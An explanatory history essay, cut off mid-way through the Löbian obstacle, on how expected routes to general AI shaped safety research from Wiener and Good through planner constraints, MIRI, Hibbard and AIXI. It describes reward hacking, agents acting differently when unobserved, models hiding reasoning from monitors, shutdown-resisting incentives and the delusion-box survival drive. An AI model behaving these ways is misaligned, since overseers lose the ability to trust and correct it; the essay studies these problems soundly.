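# How expectations about the route to general AI shaped AI safety research

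## What a technical paradigm is and how it enters a safety agenda

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence (AI) systems from causing serious harm. Much of it concerns general AI (AGI), meaning a system that can do most intellectual tasks about as well as people can. For most of the field's history nobody had such a system to examine, so researchers studied the kind they expected someone to build. Their expectations changed several times after 1960. At one time or another they expected general AI to come from programs written by hand, a program that rewrites itself, a scanned human brain run as software, agents that learn by trial and error, or very large models of text. Each expectation led to a different list of urgent safety problems.

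A safety researcher in 2017 might have studied why a cleaning robot breaks a vase, an example from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). In 2025 the same researcher might have studied whether anyone can trust the reasoning that a model writes down before it answers. At least two researchers, Victoria Krakovna and Shane Legg of the AI company DeepMind, made roughly this move. They co-wrote *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), by Leike, Martic and colleagues, which introduced small test environments for problems like the vase. They also co-wrote *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, a position paper on monitoring written reasoning. Both groups had in mind systems far more capable than those that existed when they wrote, and the 2017 group explicitly named artificial general intelligence. Between the two papers, researchers changed their expectations about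 which method would produce such systems.

### Basic terms

A paradigm is a family of methods for building AI, together with the assumptions they share about what a system is and how it gets its abilities. Two examples are writing rules by hand and training a neural network (a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers) on data. A safety agenda is a set of problems that a group of researchers considers urgent, together with the methods they propose for working on them. For instance, Leike and colleagues listed eight problems, including how to build an agent that neither seeks nor avoids interruption, and proposed measuring progress on each in a purpose-built environment.

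Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system by trial and error to collect more of a numerical reward. Leike and colleagues describe it in the standard form, a Markov decision process, which has a set of states *S*, a set of actions *A*, a rule *T* that gives the probability of each next state after a given action in a given state, and a reward function *R* that assigns a number to each pair of state and action. At each time step the agent observes the state *s*, takes an action *a*, receives the reward *R(s, a)* and moves to a new state according to *T*. In several of their environments, which are grids of at most ten cells by ten, the agent gains 50 points for reaching a goal cell and loses 1 point per step. A ten-step route earns 40 points and a twenty-step route earns 30, so training favours the shorter one.

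The reward function is the rule that assigns the numerical reward during RL. *Demanding and Designing Aligned Cognitive Architectures* (Holtman, 2021) describes one for business use, in which software looks up the profit a company made during the time step and delivers that figure as the reward. Reward hacking is collecting high reward in a way the designers did not intend. In a toy garden from *Parenting* (2019), an agent has to water dry plants, and its reward depends on how many cells of the garden look green. If the agent steps into a bucket of water, the entire garden appears green, so it can collect the reward without watering anything.

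A utility function is more abstract. It ranks outcomes by assigning each one a number, and its definition makes no reference to training. Theorists assume that an ideal agent maximises its utility. When the agent is unsure what an action will lead to, it multiplies the utility of each outcome *o* by its probability and adds up the results, so the expected utility of an action *a* is Σ P(*o* | *a*) · U(*o*). In a well-known example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, an agent's utility is the number of paperclips in existence. This agent would choose an even chance of thirty paperclips or none over a guaranteed ten, because the gamble's expected utility is 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 0 = 15.

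A language model predicts the next word of a text from the words before it. Given "the capital of France is", a good one assigns a high probability to "Paris". In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model learns to predict text from a very large collection, before its developers adapt it for any particular purpose. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023) recounts that the language model GPT-3, with only pretraining and suitable instructions, could add numbers, summarise passages and answer questions.

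### Kuhn and the sociology of expectations

The historian of science Thomas Kuhn popularized the word "paradigm". In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), he used it for the achievements and standards from which members of a scientific community learn what good problems and solutions look like. Before a field has its first paradigm, rival schools argue over fundamentals. Safety researchers have called their field pre-paradigmatic because it fits this description. Leike and colleagues wrote that it "still lacks a general consensus on its research problems". AI researchers tend to use the word more loosely, for a way of building systems. Korbak and colleagues, for example, describe pretraining followed by training on human feedback as a "previous paradigm", though it was only a few years old when they wrote. A field that lacks a paradigm in Kuhn's sense can still depend heavily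 on one in the looser sense, by adopting the assumptions of whichever method its members expect to prevail.

Sociologists have studied this kind of dependence in other technologies. The sociology of expectations examines how beliefs about future technologies affect what people do now. Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006) introduced a journal issue on the subject in *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) applies the approach to AGI and summarises its central claim that promising a technology attracts investment, talent and legitimacy, which make the promise more likely to come true. In a workshop background paper, *Expectations in Nanotechnology and in Energy*, Borup and Konrad (2004) wrote that visions of the future steer measurements, calculations and models inside the laboratory as well as national research policy. They also described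 cycles of hype and disappointment, in which an expectation gathers strength, loses its hold on people more or less suddenly, and may later return in altered form.

### How an expectation enters an agenda

An expectation about how general AI will be built can enter a safety agenda through the formal model researchers assume, the environments they test in, the failures they imagine, and the people organisations hire and fund.

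Anyone who wants to derive results about a system that nobody has built must first assume a model of it. According to Burden, safety thinkers moved from futurist speculation to decision theory in the 2000s and modelled advanced AI as a rational agent that maximises expected value. Under that model, most of what could go wrong had to be a fault in the function being maximised. Leike and colleagues also defined safety problems in terms of a reward function, *R*. They gave each environment a second function, *R\**, which records what the designers want and which the agent never observes. If *R* and *R\** differ, the designers face a specification problem; if the two are identical and the agent still does badly, they face a robustness problem. The division is clear and useful, but it presupposes a system with a reward function. The agents in this work moved around grids and wrote no text, so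 the question of whether an agent's written reasoning is honest could not arise.

Holtman thinks the reward-maximising model has narrowed the debate. He grants that it has made AI research more productive by giving researchers something to measure, but he argues that it obscures designs in which maximisation is only one component. Suppose a regulator wants an AI system that obeys the law. A designer could copy a law-abiding company, where a compliance officer blocks illegal proposals whatever their effect on profit. A filter of hand-written legal rules would do the same for the reward maximiser, which would choose only among the actions that pass. Holtman expects that a machine learning researcher asked for the same thing would propose a research project on neural networks that convert statutes into rules automatically, and the discussion would have to wait for the result. He calls this effect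 of fashion a "narrative pull". He relies on argument and professional experience and does not count what researchers propose, but his example does show that a safety demand can look unsolved merely because the available solution belongs to an older paradigm.

Burden questions the model on different grounds, arguing that general intelligence does not require maximising a utility function, because people are the most generally intelligent species known and do not obviously maximise one. Whether advanced AI systems will behave like utility maximisers remains disputed, partly because goal-directed systems may be more commercially valuable.

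Test environments influence a safety agenda in a more practical way. Leike and colleagues pointed out that shared data sets and simulated games had sped up other parts of machine learning, and they wanted the same for safety. But only some safety problems can be expressed in a grid with four possible moves. They left out interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a trained system), problems with several agents, formal verification, reward learning, and the oversight of work that people cannot easily judge. They said explicitly that they left these problems out because they were harder to express as grids, not because they were unimportant. Researchers who took the suite as a guide to the field would have seen a set of problems chosen partly for technical convenience.

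"AI Safety Gridworlds" gives a reasonable defence of such simple tests. An algorithm that behaves unsafely in a small grid is unlikely to behave safely in a complicated setting, so the grid works as a minimal check. But this defence covers only algorithms that can be run in the grid, so it doesn't apply to a system whose abilities come from somewhere else, such as a large body of human text.

The assumed model also affects which disasters researchers think of. Bostrom started from the picture of an agent with a utility function and described a superintelligent system that turns the Earth into a paperclip factory and resists anyone who might interfere, since interference would mean fewer paperclips. Burden describes a related but more exact result by Soares and colleagues about an agent with a shutdown button. If the agent assigns too low a utility to being shut down, it resists. If the utility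 is too high, it has a reason to make its overseers press the button. If the designers balance the two so that the agent is indifferent, it has an incentive to take large risks and to force a shutdown in all but the best outcomes. This problem matters for an agent whose behaviour follows from the utilities assigned to outcomes, but how far it applies to a system that learned its behaviour in some other way is a separate question.

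Some imagined failures survive a change of method. In one of the 2017 grids, a supervisor is present in half of the episodes and punishes a forbidden shortcut only in those. The worry was that a capable agent could behave well during tests and differently afterwards. Korbak and colleagues worry that a model that knows it is being monitored may hide its reasoning. In both cases, the concern is that a system may treat observed and unobserved situations differently. Little else in the experiments carries over. The grid gives the agent a signal that shows whether the supervisor is there, whereas a language model would have to infer whether it was being observed.

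Expectations about the route to general AI also affect who works on safety. Burden dates a new era of safety research from shortly after 2014, when Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and the success of deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers) drew talent and money into the field. Deep learning also gave researchers a clearer idea of what advanced AI might look like, and they began to do more experiments in what had been a largely theoretical field. Expectations and recruitment reinforce each other, because a field that expects general AI to come from neural networks has reason to recruit people who can train them, and those people will tend to see problems that they can study by training networks. Borup and Konrad describe a similar loop in other technologies, where a vague promise leads to specific requirements, the requirements justify funding and a project, and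 the project's results lead people to adjust the promise.

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* identifies four ways ideas develop and spread among safety researchers: online community-building (including career advice and web forums), forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. A newcomer may therefore pick up a view of how AI will develop along with advice on what to work on.

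Researchers' tastes also matter. Holtman observes that mainstream machine learning researchers take the reward function as given and work only on maximising it, which offers a career with objective benchmarks and few political quarrels. Writing a good reward function means negotiating with everyone the system will affect, and most of the technical experts he tried to interest in this work ignored or deflected him. He suspects that this reluctance explains some of the enthusiasm for having machines learn the reward function from people. His evidence is his own experience, and he partly accepts the less cynical explanation that learning the function saves labour.

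Researchers' recollections of what they once expected can be unreliable. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, studied the transplantation of animal organs into people and noted that people commonly redefine their earlier expectations to fit what happened. A safety researcher who recalls having always doubted a failed approach may be doing the same. Papers from the time are better evidence of what people expected, although their authors had reasons to make their chosen approach sound promising.

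### Working early and working late

If safety researchers wait until they know which method will produce general AI, they may have too little time left, and Burden remarks that alignment research (work on making AI systems act on the values of the people they serve) is proving harder than making AI more capable. But starting early means guessing the method, and researchers who guess wrong may solve problems that the actual systems do not have.

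The harm done by a wrong guess about which method will lead to general AI depends on how much of the work carries over to other methods. A general question, such as how to tell whether a system behaves well only when it is observed, may apply to many kinds of system. A particular solution usually applies to fewer. Leike and colleagues penalised an agent by 5 points for pushing a box against a wall and by 10 for pushing it into a corner, and they acknowledged that measures tailored to one environment do not necessarily extend to other instances of the same problem. Disagreements about early work are therefore often about both the probability that the expected method will lead to general AI and the share of the work that would keep its value if it didn't.

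Safety researchers who study existing systems still have to guess how future ones will be built. Korbak and colleagues could examine the reasoning of models already in use, but they warned that its readability may depend on current training methods, and that a new architecture could reason without producing any text. They also treated this as something developers can influence, and advised them to consider whether people can still monitor a model's reasoning when deciding which architectures to adopt and which models to deploy.

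## Written programs and learning machines, 1960 to 1994

In 1960 nearly every computer followed instructions that a programmer had written out in full, but a few programs adjusted themselves with experience. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), argued in the journal *Science* that year that these learning programs showed machines could escape their makers' control. Arthur Samuel, an IBM engineer who had written a learning program for checkers, disagreed in the same journal later that year.

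### Wiener and Samuel

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, began with how a game-playing machine chooses its moves. The simplest kind scores each legal move on a few factors, such as the pieces it wins and the mobility it leaves, and plays the move with the highest score. In the linear case, the score is *w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …*, where each *f* is a factor and each *w* is a weight set by the programmer. The weights never change, so an opponent finds the machine's play rigid. Between games, a learning machine reviews the record of past games and looks for the weights that best match the games it won. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play such machines were markedly better at checkers than the people who had programmed them. They were still clumsy in the endgame, because most of them used the same strategy throughout the game.

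Wiener admitted that the programmer still chose the factors. But nobody had chosen the final weights or foreseen the tactics, so he concluded that the machines were no longer completely under their makers' control. He also argued that people might be able to work out in principle why a machine did what it did, but only long after it had finished. An off switch doesn't solve this, because the operator has to know when to use it. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because they send back no information about his position. In another example, the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum productivity and goes bankrupt over unsold bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

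Wiener's most serious example was nuclear war. A machine could not be trained on real nuclear wars, because enough of them to learn from would probably wipe out humanity. Its makers would have to train it on war games instead. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points and sacrifice the country. Wiener wrote that people who cannot interfere with a machine once it has started had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

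Samuel's reply appeared in September, four months after Wiener's article. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* includes an extract, in which Samuel wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or are derived from the programmer's by rules the programmer specified. He thought that anyone who disagreed must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines. The dispute reached the newspapers, and Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* reproduces a 1960 headline in which IBM's experts denied that electronic brains were a threat. IBM had a commercial interest in that answer, but Samuel also had a real argument, and he kept to it. Two years later, Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the technology "neither a myth nor a threat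 to man".

Samuel and Wiener agreed on most of the facts about the checkers program. Samuel had written the learning rule, and the rule had produced play that he could not match. They disagreed about whether someone who specifies how a machine learns has also specified what it will do. Samuel thought the learned weights were just consequences of his instructions. Wiener thought the programmer had authority over the results only as far as he could foresee and correct them.

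Samuel's denial that machines have a will does not answer Wiener's main worry, which did not depend on machines having one. Wiener retold the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, in which a boy orders a broom to carry water and nearly drowns because it keeps obeying. In his other stories, too, the harm comes from wishes granted literally. If a machine does exactly what its instructions imply, as Samuel insisted, then a mistake in the instructions is all the more dangerous. Wiener also put much of the blame on people. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview with U.S. News & World Report, he said that the danger was "essentially intellectual laziness" about what machines can and cannot do.

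Samuel returned to the subject two decades later, in his 1981 draft comments on an older paper by Wiener. He recalled that in 1952 Wiener had seen no great harm in computers, because he believed that their "spatial inferiority" to the brain would always limit them severely. Wiener became much more worried as he raised his estimate of what machines could do, and by 1960 he saw no specific foreseeable limit to the levels of strategy at which they might learn. Samuel thought the gap between computer and brain had narrowed greatly, but he still judged Wiener's fears "largely unjustified". His confidence came from his view of what a program is, which faster hardware gave him no reason to revise.

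Samuel's claim remains true in a narrow sense, since even a very large neural network runs on code that people wrote, but it has proved a poor guide to what such a network will do. Fortune's *Will the computer outwit man?* (1964) shows the assumption behind the claim. It noted that people often cannot say how they recognise a pattern, and concluded that a researcher must nevertheless specify the method before a computer can imitate them. Training later removed that requirement. Developers now supply examples and an objective, and the network learns ways of classifying that nobody wrote down and that its developers may be unable to explain.

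Wiener's warning about purposes has lasted better than his argument from speed, which depends more on circumstances. The agent that steps into a bucket to make a whole garden look watered is a small example of the problem he described. A LessWrong forum post, *Norbert Wiener's paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*, notes a strong overlap between his article and later discussions of AI risk. The argument from speed is strong for a machine that acts in the world faster than anyone can follow, but weaker where developers can test a system many times and examine the results before they rely on it. Samuel could fairly say in 1981 that no disaster had happened, but few computers then in use learned anything, so their record was weak evidence about learning machines.

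### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The statistician I. J. Good also expected machines that learn, and he expected them to become much more intelligent than people. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century.

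Later writers often quote this argument without Good's engineering proposals. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain a very large artificial neural network. He reasoned from the human cortex, which he estimated to have about five billion neurons, each with thousands of connections and a great many working at once. A computer might send pulses a million times faster than a brain, but Good thought it would probably still need millions of units working in parallel. He admitted that this was uncertain, since a machine with reliable parts might need fewer operations than the brain. He suggested connecting the units with tiny radio transmitters and receivers, so that the accuracy of the tuning between two artificial neurons would determine the strength of their connection.

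Good also described how the network would learn. Each connection would have a limited set of possible strengths. When a connection helped to activate or inhibit a neuron, its strength would have a small chance of rising one step, and after a period without use, a small chance of falling one step. The chances had to be small, or the network would change too quickly to be useful. An instructor would teach the machine through positive and negative reinforcement, much as one teaches a child. Good thought the machine would have to be fluent in ordinary language so that it and its teacher could instruct each other quickly. Its designers would not need to solve the problems of meaning first, because the network could learn meanings from experience.

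Good imagined a large network that learns from experience and handles language. In broad outline, this resembles the systems of the 2020s more closely than most of what researchers built in the decades between. He was wrong about the date and about using radio sets to build the network.

Good had much less to say about safety. He wrote that the ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He expected to get the method of control from the machine itself, but people could rely on its advice only if they already had grounds to trust it. He described in some detail how to teach the machine other things, but not how to teach it docility. Wiener had already given a reason for doubt when he compared intelligent machines to slaves. He wrote that owners want a slave to be both clever and obedient,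 but complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together.

Good mentioned that humans might become redundant, that a machine might feel pain, and that it might be wrong to dismantle one when it became obsolete. He cited an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth £100,000 million to the world, and valued the machine at a million times as much, "although the sign is uncertain". But he opened the paper by claiming that human survival depended on building such a machine early, which left little reason to settle the question of control first.

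His forecast of a neural network therefore produced no research on how to make one safe. Burden notes that thinking about alignment still lacked a formal framework. The part of Good's paper that did influence safety research was its argument that an intelligent machine could design better machines. That argument does not mention neural networks, so theorists of self-rewriting AI could later adopt it while holding quite different expectations about the machine.

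### Safety as a constraint on plans

By the early 1990s some researchers had a formal framework, though for a different kind of machine. Much AI research was then symbolic, meaning that programs used rules to derive new statements from explicit statements about the world, such as "this file is on the disk". One important kind of symbolic program was the planner. Weld (1994) explains in *An Introduction to Least Commitment Planning* that a planner takes three inputs, all in a formal language: descriptions of the world, the goal, and the possible actions. It outputs a sequence of actions that achieves the goal from any starting situation that fits the description of the world.

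Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni of the University of Washington wanted to make such programs safe. Etzioni's group was building "softbots", agents that carry out a user's requests by issuing commands to a computer, and a softbot could do real damage with an ordinary delete command. Weld and Etzioni (1994) took the title of their paper, *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)*, from Isaac Asimov's fictional laws, under which a robot must obey people unless obeying would harm someone. They asked how to define harm formally, how an agent could avoid it without an impractical amount of computation, how to settle conflicts between avoiding harm and achieving the agent's goals, and when an agent should stop people from harming themselves.

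They addressed part of this by giving the planner two kinds of condition besides its goal. Let *C* be a statement about the world, *s₀* the state before the plan begins, and *s₁* to *sₙ* the states after each of the plan's *n* actions.

- **dont-disturb(*C*)**: if *C* is true in *s₀*, it must remain true in every state from *s₁* to *sₙ*. This condition overrides the user's orders, so if every plan that achieves the goal would violate it, the agent must refuse.
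- **restore(*C*)**: if *C* is true in *s₀*, it must be true again in *sₙ*, unless the goal itself requires *C* to be false. The agent may make *C* false along the way.

In Weld and Etzioni's example, a user tells an agent to bring disk use below 90 percent. The agent succeeds by deleting irreplaceable files that nobody had backed up to tape. The user never asked it to keep those files, and the goal doesn't distinguish between good and disastrous ways of freeing space.

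A hypothetical example shows how the condition prevents this. Suppose the disk is 94 percent full. An old draft that is already on tape takes up 2 percent, and a new paper with no backup takes up 5 percent. The planner can delete a file or copy one to tape. If it only has to satisfy the goal, it can delete the new paper, which brings the disk to 89 percent in one step.

With dont-disturb(*C*) added, where *C* is the condition that a file is on the disk or on tape, the planner must reject the plan to delete the new paper. *C* is initially true of the paper, which is only on the disk, and deleting it would make *C* false. Deleting the old draft is safe because a copy remains on tape, but this only brings the disk down to 92 percent. The planner can instead copy the new paper to tape and then delete it from the disk. This brings the disk down to 89 percent and keeps *C* true throughout, since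 the paper is always in at least one of the two places. If the tape drive were broken, no permitted plan would reach the goal, and the agent would have to refuse the order.

The restore condition requires the agent to tidy up after itself. For example, to find a phrase in a compressed file, the agent has to decompress it. Under dont-disturb(the file is compressed), the agent could not do this. Under restore(the file is compressed), it can, but it must compress the file again before it finishes. If the user asks for a decompressed file, the agent leaves it decompressed, because orders take priority over tidying up.

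This provides stronger safety than testing can. If the planner's description of the world is correct, every plan it accepts satisfies the conditions, even plans that nobody has tried. But someone has to write the conditions, and the planner won't check for any harm the conditions leave out. A general ban on changing anything would not help, because every useful action changes something.

The guarantee also depends on an accurate description of the world. The description must include which files are on tape and everything that each command does, and nobody else can change the disk while the planner works. Researchers found ways to plan with incomplete information, but the information their planners did have still needed to be correct. These requirements are reasonable for a file system, where software can look up most of the relevant facts. They are much harder to meet in a kitchen, where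 the agent would first have to work out from a camera image whether the object on the shelf was a vase.

Learned systems lack the parts of the method that made the guarantee possible. A neural network trained to act usually has no list of actions with their effects stated in logic, and it need not produce a complete plan before it starts, so its designers have nothing to check against *C* in advance. They can still put a separate program between the network and the computer to block certain commands, such as deleting a file with no backup. But this filter blocks only the commands it has rules for, and someone must still be able to state the harm in terms a program can recognise.

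Weld and Etzioni predicted that society would reject autonomous agents unless researchers had a credible way to make them safe. That prediction has not held up well, since people now let language models run commands on their computers without any comparable guarantee. Their call for safe agents drew at least one direct reply, Pynadath and Tambe's *Revisiting Asimov's First Law* (2001). Safety researchers later returned to the problem of the deleted files, this time for agents trained by reinforcement learning rather than planners. They called it the problem of side effects and tried to solve it with numerical penalties instead of logical conditions.

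## Self-rewriting AI designed from theory, 2000 to 2018

Weld and Etzioni's planner checked every plan against written conditions, but it could not change its own code. A program that rewrites itself might remove such conditions if they slowed it down. In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence to create a self-improving program that would be good for humanity. The institute later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Its researchers expected general AI to come from a small team that understood intelligence well enough to design it deliberately, and they wanted something close to a proof that the design would stay safe.

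### Seed AI and Friendly AI

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) took as his default scenario a single "seed" AI, a program designed to improve itself. It would write a better version of itself, which would then do the same. Good had predicted a similar intelligence explosion from a large neural network with a human teacher, but Yudkowsky expected a program that could understand and revise its own design. He thought it might become superintelligent within weeks or hours and then gain nearly absolute physical power through nanotechnology, which would let it build machines molecule by molecule.

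Yudkowsky called an AI Friendly if its actions benefited people and did not harm them. He wanted safety researchers to be conservative in the way a bridge engineer is, planning for ten times the expected traffic, most of it heavy trucks, and not in the way a toll bridge investor is, assuming half the expected traffic. He thought they should assume that the AI changes quickly without human help, and that nobody can shut it down if the first version goes wrong. A design that stayed Friendly under those conditions would probably also be safe controlling city traffic, but a safe traffic controller might not stay safe if it had nanotechnology.

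The goal therefore had to be right before the first run and survive every rewrite, including those that drastically changed the program's intelligence and view of the world. The institute usually explained its hope that a goal could survive with a story about Gandhi. If someone offers Gandhi a pill that will make him want to kill people, he refuses it because he does not want people to die. An AI with a good goal should likewise reject any rewrite that would replace the goal, if it can predict the rewrite's effects.

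For a program's goal to survive many rewrites, each rewrite must be extremely reliable. Suppose a program rewrites itself a million times, and each rewrite has an independent one-in-a-million chance of damaging its goal. The chance that the goal survives them all is (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000, or about 37 percent. Testing can seldom show that software has even a one-in-a-million chance of failure, so theorists who expected long chains of rewrites had good reason to look to mathematical proof.

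Yudkowsky divided the problem of Friendly AI into three parts instead of proposing a list of prohibitions. Content is the decisions the AI should make, acquisition is its ability to learn them, and structure is whatever makes it want to learn them. He considered structure the problem unique to Friendly AI. Programmers would certainly make mistakes about content, but an AI with the right structure would help find and correct them.

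Three years later, Yudkowsky (2004) revised his account of the content in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. He proposed that the AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, to the extent that their wishes would then agree. Burden describes this as a design philosophy rather than a blueprint and points out that it does not specify how much agreement is enough. Yudkowsky expected parts of the document to be out of date within weeks, and later added a note saying that this had happened in two days.

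In 2001 Yudkowsky listed "self-opaque neural nets" among the assumptions that were too convenient to rely on. A network that does not understand its own workings cannot skilfully rewrite its goals or resist its programmers' corrections, so it would be easier to keep Friendly. He also told designers not to count on being able to observe the AI's thoughts, because that too was a convenient assumption. The large networks of the 2020s did not redesign their own goals by reading their code, but their developers could not easily read those goals.

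In 2008 he raised a different objection in a book chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*. He wrote that users of a neural network had no idea how it reached its decisions, and that nobody could easily make it transparent. Programs produced by simulated evolution had a similar fault, since they might do what the designer asked under the tested circumstances but also do something else. Friendly AI, as he conceived it, needed a goal that stayed exactly the same through repeated self-improvement, so he concluded that the most powerful methods of the day were basically incompatible with it. In blog posts that year he also mocked the argument that a network must become intelligent because it resembles a human brain, and asked why nobody compared it to an earthworm's brain.

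He was forecasting what would work and separately judging what would be safe, so he would still have had a reason to work on something else even if neural networks had looked likely to succeed. Deep learning later undermined his forecast, but not his complaint that the networks were opaque.

### Hibbard and the smiling faces

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, expected superintelligent machines to learn by reinforcement. His 2001 article *Super-Intelligent Machines* proposed a safety method for such machines. Developers would first train simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then build this ability into more powerful machines as the source of reward, so that a machine's actions were reinforced when people were happy. He also wanted the machines to learn to predict future happiness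 and use the predictions as values.

Yudkowsky objected that a superintelligent machine rewarded for smiles might fill the galaxy with "tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces". Hibbard replied in 2006 that this assumed an absurdly poor implementation. He argued that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, they could also build a recogniser more accurate than any person, and it would not mistake a molecular picture for a happy human being.

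Yudkowsky answered in 2008 with a story about a neural network that learned to detect tanks in photographs of forests. It also passed a test on photographs its makers had held back. But the photographs with tanks came from cloudy days and those without came from sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. The story is probably a legend, but the error it describes is real. A set of examples usually fits many rules, which can disagree about cases unlike the examples. Some rules that fit every training photograph would give tiny pictures of smiles the same label as real smiles, and a superintelligent machine could produce such pictures in enormous numbers.

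Hibbard was right that greater intelligence would help a machine tell a picture from a person, but this ability would not change what the machine was rewarded for. If the reward came from an older recogniser that scored the picture highly, a more intelligent machine would only be better at exploiting the score. Hibbard's reply would work if the recogniser improved along with the machine and judged happiness correctly in situations its makers had never considered. Yudkowsky doubted that examples alone could ensure this.

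Hibbard and Yudkowsky also disagreed about politics. Hibbard wanted public regulation of intelligent machines and criticised the Singularity Institute for neglecting it. His technical proposal was closer than Yudkowsky's to what companies later did, which was to train language models with a reward learned from human judgements.

### AIXI and the agent that deceives itself

The argument over smiles lacked a formal model of the machine. Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist then working in Switzerland, had published one in 2000. His AIXI is an ideal reinforcement learner, defined by an equation, that can in principle cope with any environment a computer program could produce. At step *k* it chooses its action as follows:

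*aₖ* = arg max(*aₖ*) Σ(*oₖrₖ*) … max(*aₘ*) Σ(*oₘrₘ*) [*rₖ* + … + *rₘ*] · Σ(*q*) 2^(−ℓ(*q*))

The brackets directly after "max" and Σ contain what the operation ranges over.

- *k* is the present step and *m* is the last step of the agent's life.
- *a*, *o* and *r* are the action, observation and reward at each step.
- *q* is a computer program that might be generating the agent's environment. The last sum includes only programs that, when a universal computer *U* runs them with the actions *a₁* to *aₘ*, output exactly the observations and rewards *o₁r₁* to *oₘrₘ*.
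- ℓ(*q*) is the length of the program in bits, so each extra bit halves its weight, 2^(−ℓ(*q*)).
- "max" picks the best action at each future step, Σ adds up the possible results, and "arg max" returns the action with the highest total.

Suppose the agent has one step left and only two programs fit everything it has seen. In the 10-bit program, pulling a lever gives a reward of 1 and pressing a button gives nothing. In the 12-bit program, the lever gives nothing and the button gives 3. The programs' weights are 1/1024 and 1/4096. The lever scores 1 × 1/1024, or 4/4096, and the button scores 3 × 1/4096, or 3/4096, so the agent pulls the lever. If the button's reward were 5, the agent would press it instead.

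No computer can run AIXI, because it would have to consider infinitely many programs, some of which never finish. It was still valuable to theorists because they could often use it to get a definite answer about what an extremely capable reward-seeker would do. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, wrote his doctoral thesis on machine intelligence under Hutter's supervision.

In the AIXI equation, the agent values only the numbers *r* that arrive at its input, not anything in the world itself. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau examined the consequences in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). They gave an AIXI-like agent a "delusion box" that sat between it and the world. With each action, the agent could also send the box a small program, which the box applied to the next observation before the agent received it. The agent could therefore make the box report perfect success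 whatever was happening outside.

Ring and Orseau argued that a reinforcement learner would use the box. If honest work yields a reward of 0.6 per step and the box always supplies the maximum of 1, then over a hundred steps the agent gets 60 by working and 100 by using the box. Once its reward is at the maximum, the agent can increase its total only by making sure that it keeps running. Ring and Orseau therefore concluded that, under reasonable conditions, it would behave exactly like an agent whose only task is to survive. An agent that sought particular observations would also use the box, as would one that sought to predict its inputs correctly. Of the four types they compared, only an agent that sought knowledge had no use for the box, because it would learn nothing from inputs it had written itself.

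This meant that even a perfect recogniser would not be enough for Hibbard's proposal, because a machine could leave the recogniser intact and show it a film of happy people. Hibbard addressed the problem in *Model-Based Utility Functions* (2012), where he proposed that an agent should calculate utility from its model of the world instead of its raw inputs. An agent that knows about the box can then predict that using the box will change its inputs without making people happier. But its designers have to find what represents human happiness in a model that the agent learned for itself, and the model may not contain anything that closely matches their concept.

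Ring and Orseau's result is strong for an agent that calculates the consequences of every action and knows what the delusion box does. It applies less directly to a trained neural network, which tends to repeat what earned reward during training. A network that never discovered how to tamper was never rewarded for tampering. Whether it would later work out how to tamper depends on how it generalises, which cannot be determined from the AIXI equation.

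Another limitation of AIXI that mattered to MIRI is that the agent stands outside its environment and only exchanges symbols with it. AIXI considers only computable environments, and since it is not computable itself, it cannot represent a world that contains it. Its equation does not account for the fact that dropping an anvil on the agent's own computer would end its calculations. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant of MIRI later started from this limitation in *Embedded Agency* (2018), which examined how an agent should reason when it is part of the world it is reasoning about. A self-rewriting AI would need to reason this way because it edits its own code.

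### The Löbian obstacle

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff asked how an agent can justify building its successor. They called an agent "tiling" if it builds a successor like itself, which then does the same, like identical tiles repeating across a floor. According to *Tiling Agents*, a forum reference entry, the original agent needs grounds for trusting that its descendants will keep similar goals.

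Suppose an agent A₀ reasons in a formal theory *T*, a set of axioms and rules of proof that includes arithmetic. A₀ takes an action *b* only if it can prove in *T* that *b* leads to its goal *G*, written *b* → *G*. It is considering whether to build A₁, which uses the same theory and the same rule. A₁ may be faster or know more, so A₀ cannot work out in advance which action A₁ will take, only that A₁ will have proved in *T* that the action leads to *G*.

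A₀ can therefore establish that *T* proves *b* → *G* for whatever *b* its successor chooses, but it needs to conclude that *b* → *G* is true. For that, it needs the principle that if *T* proves any statement φ, then φ is true, and it must prove this principle within *T*. The principle is written □φ → φ, where □φ means "*T* proves φ".

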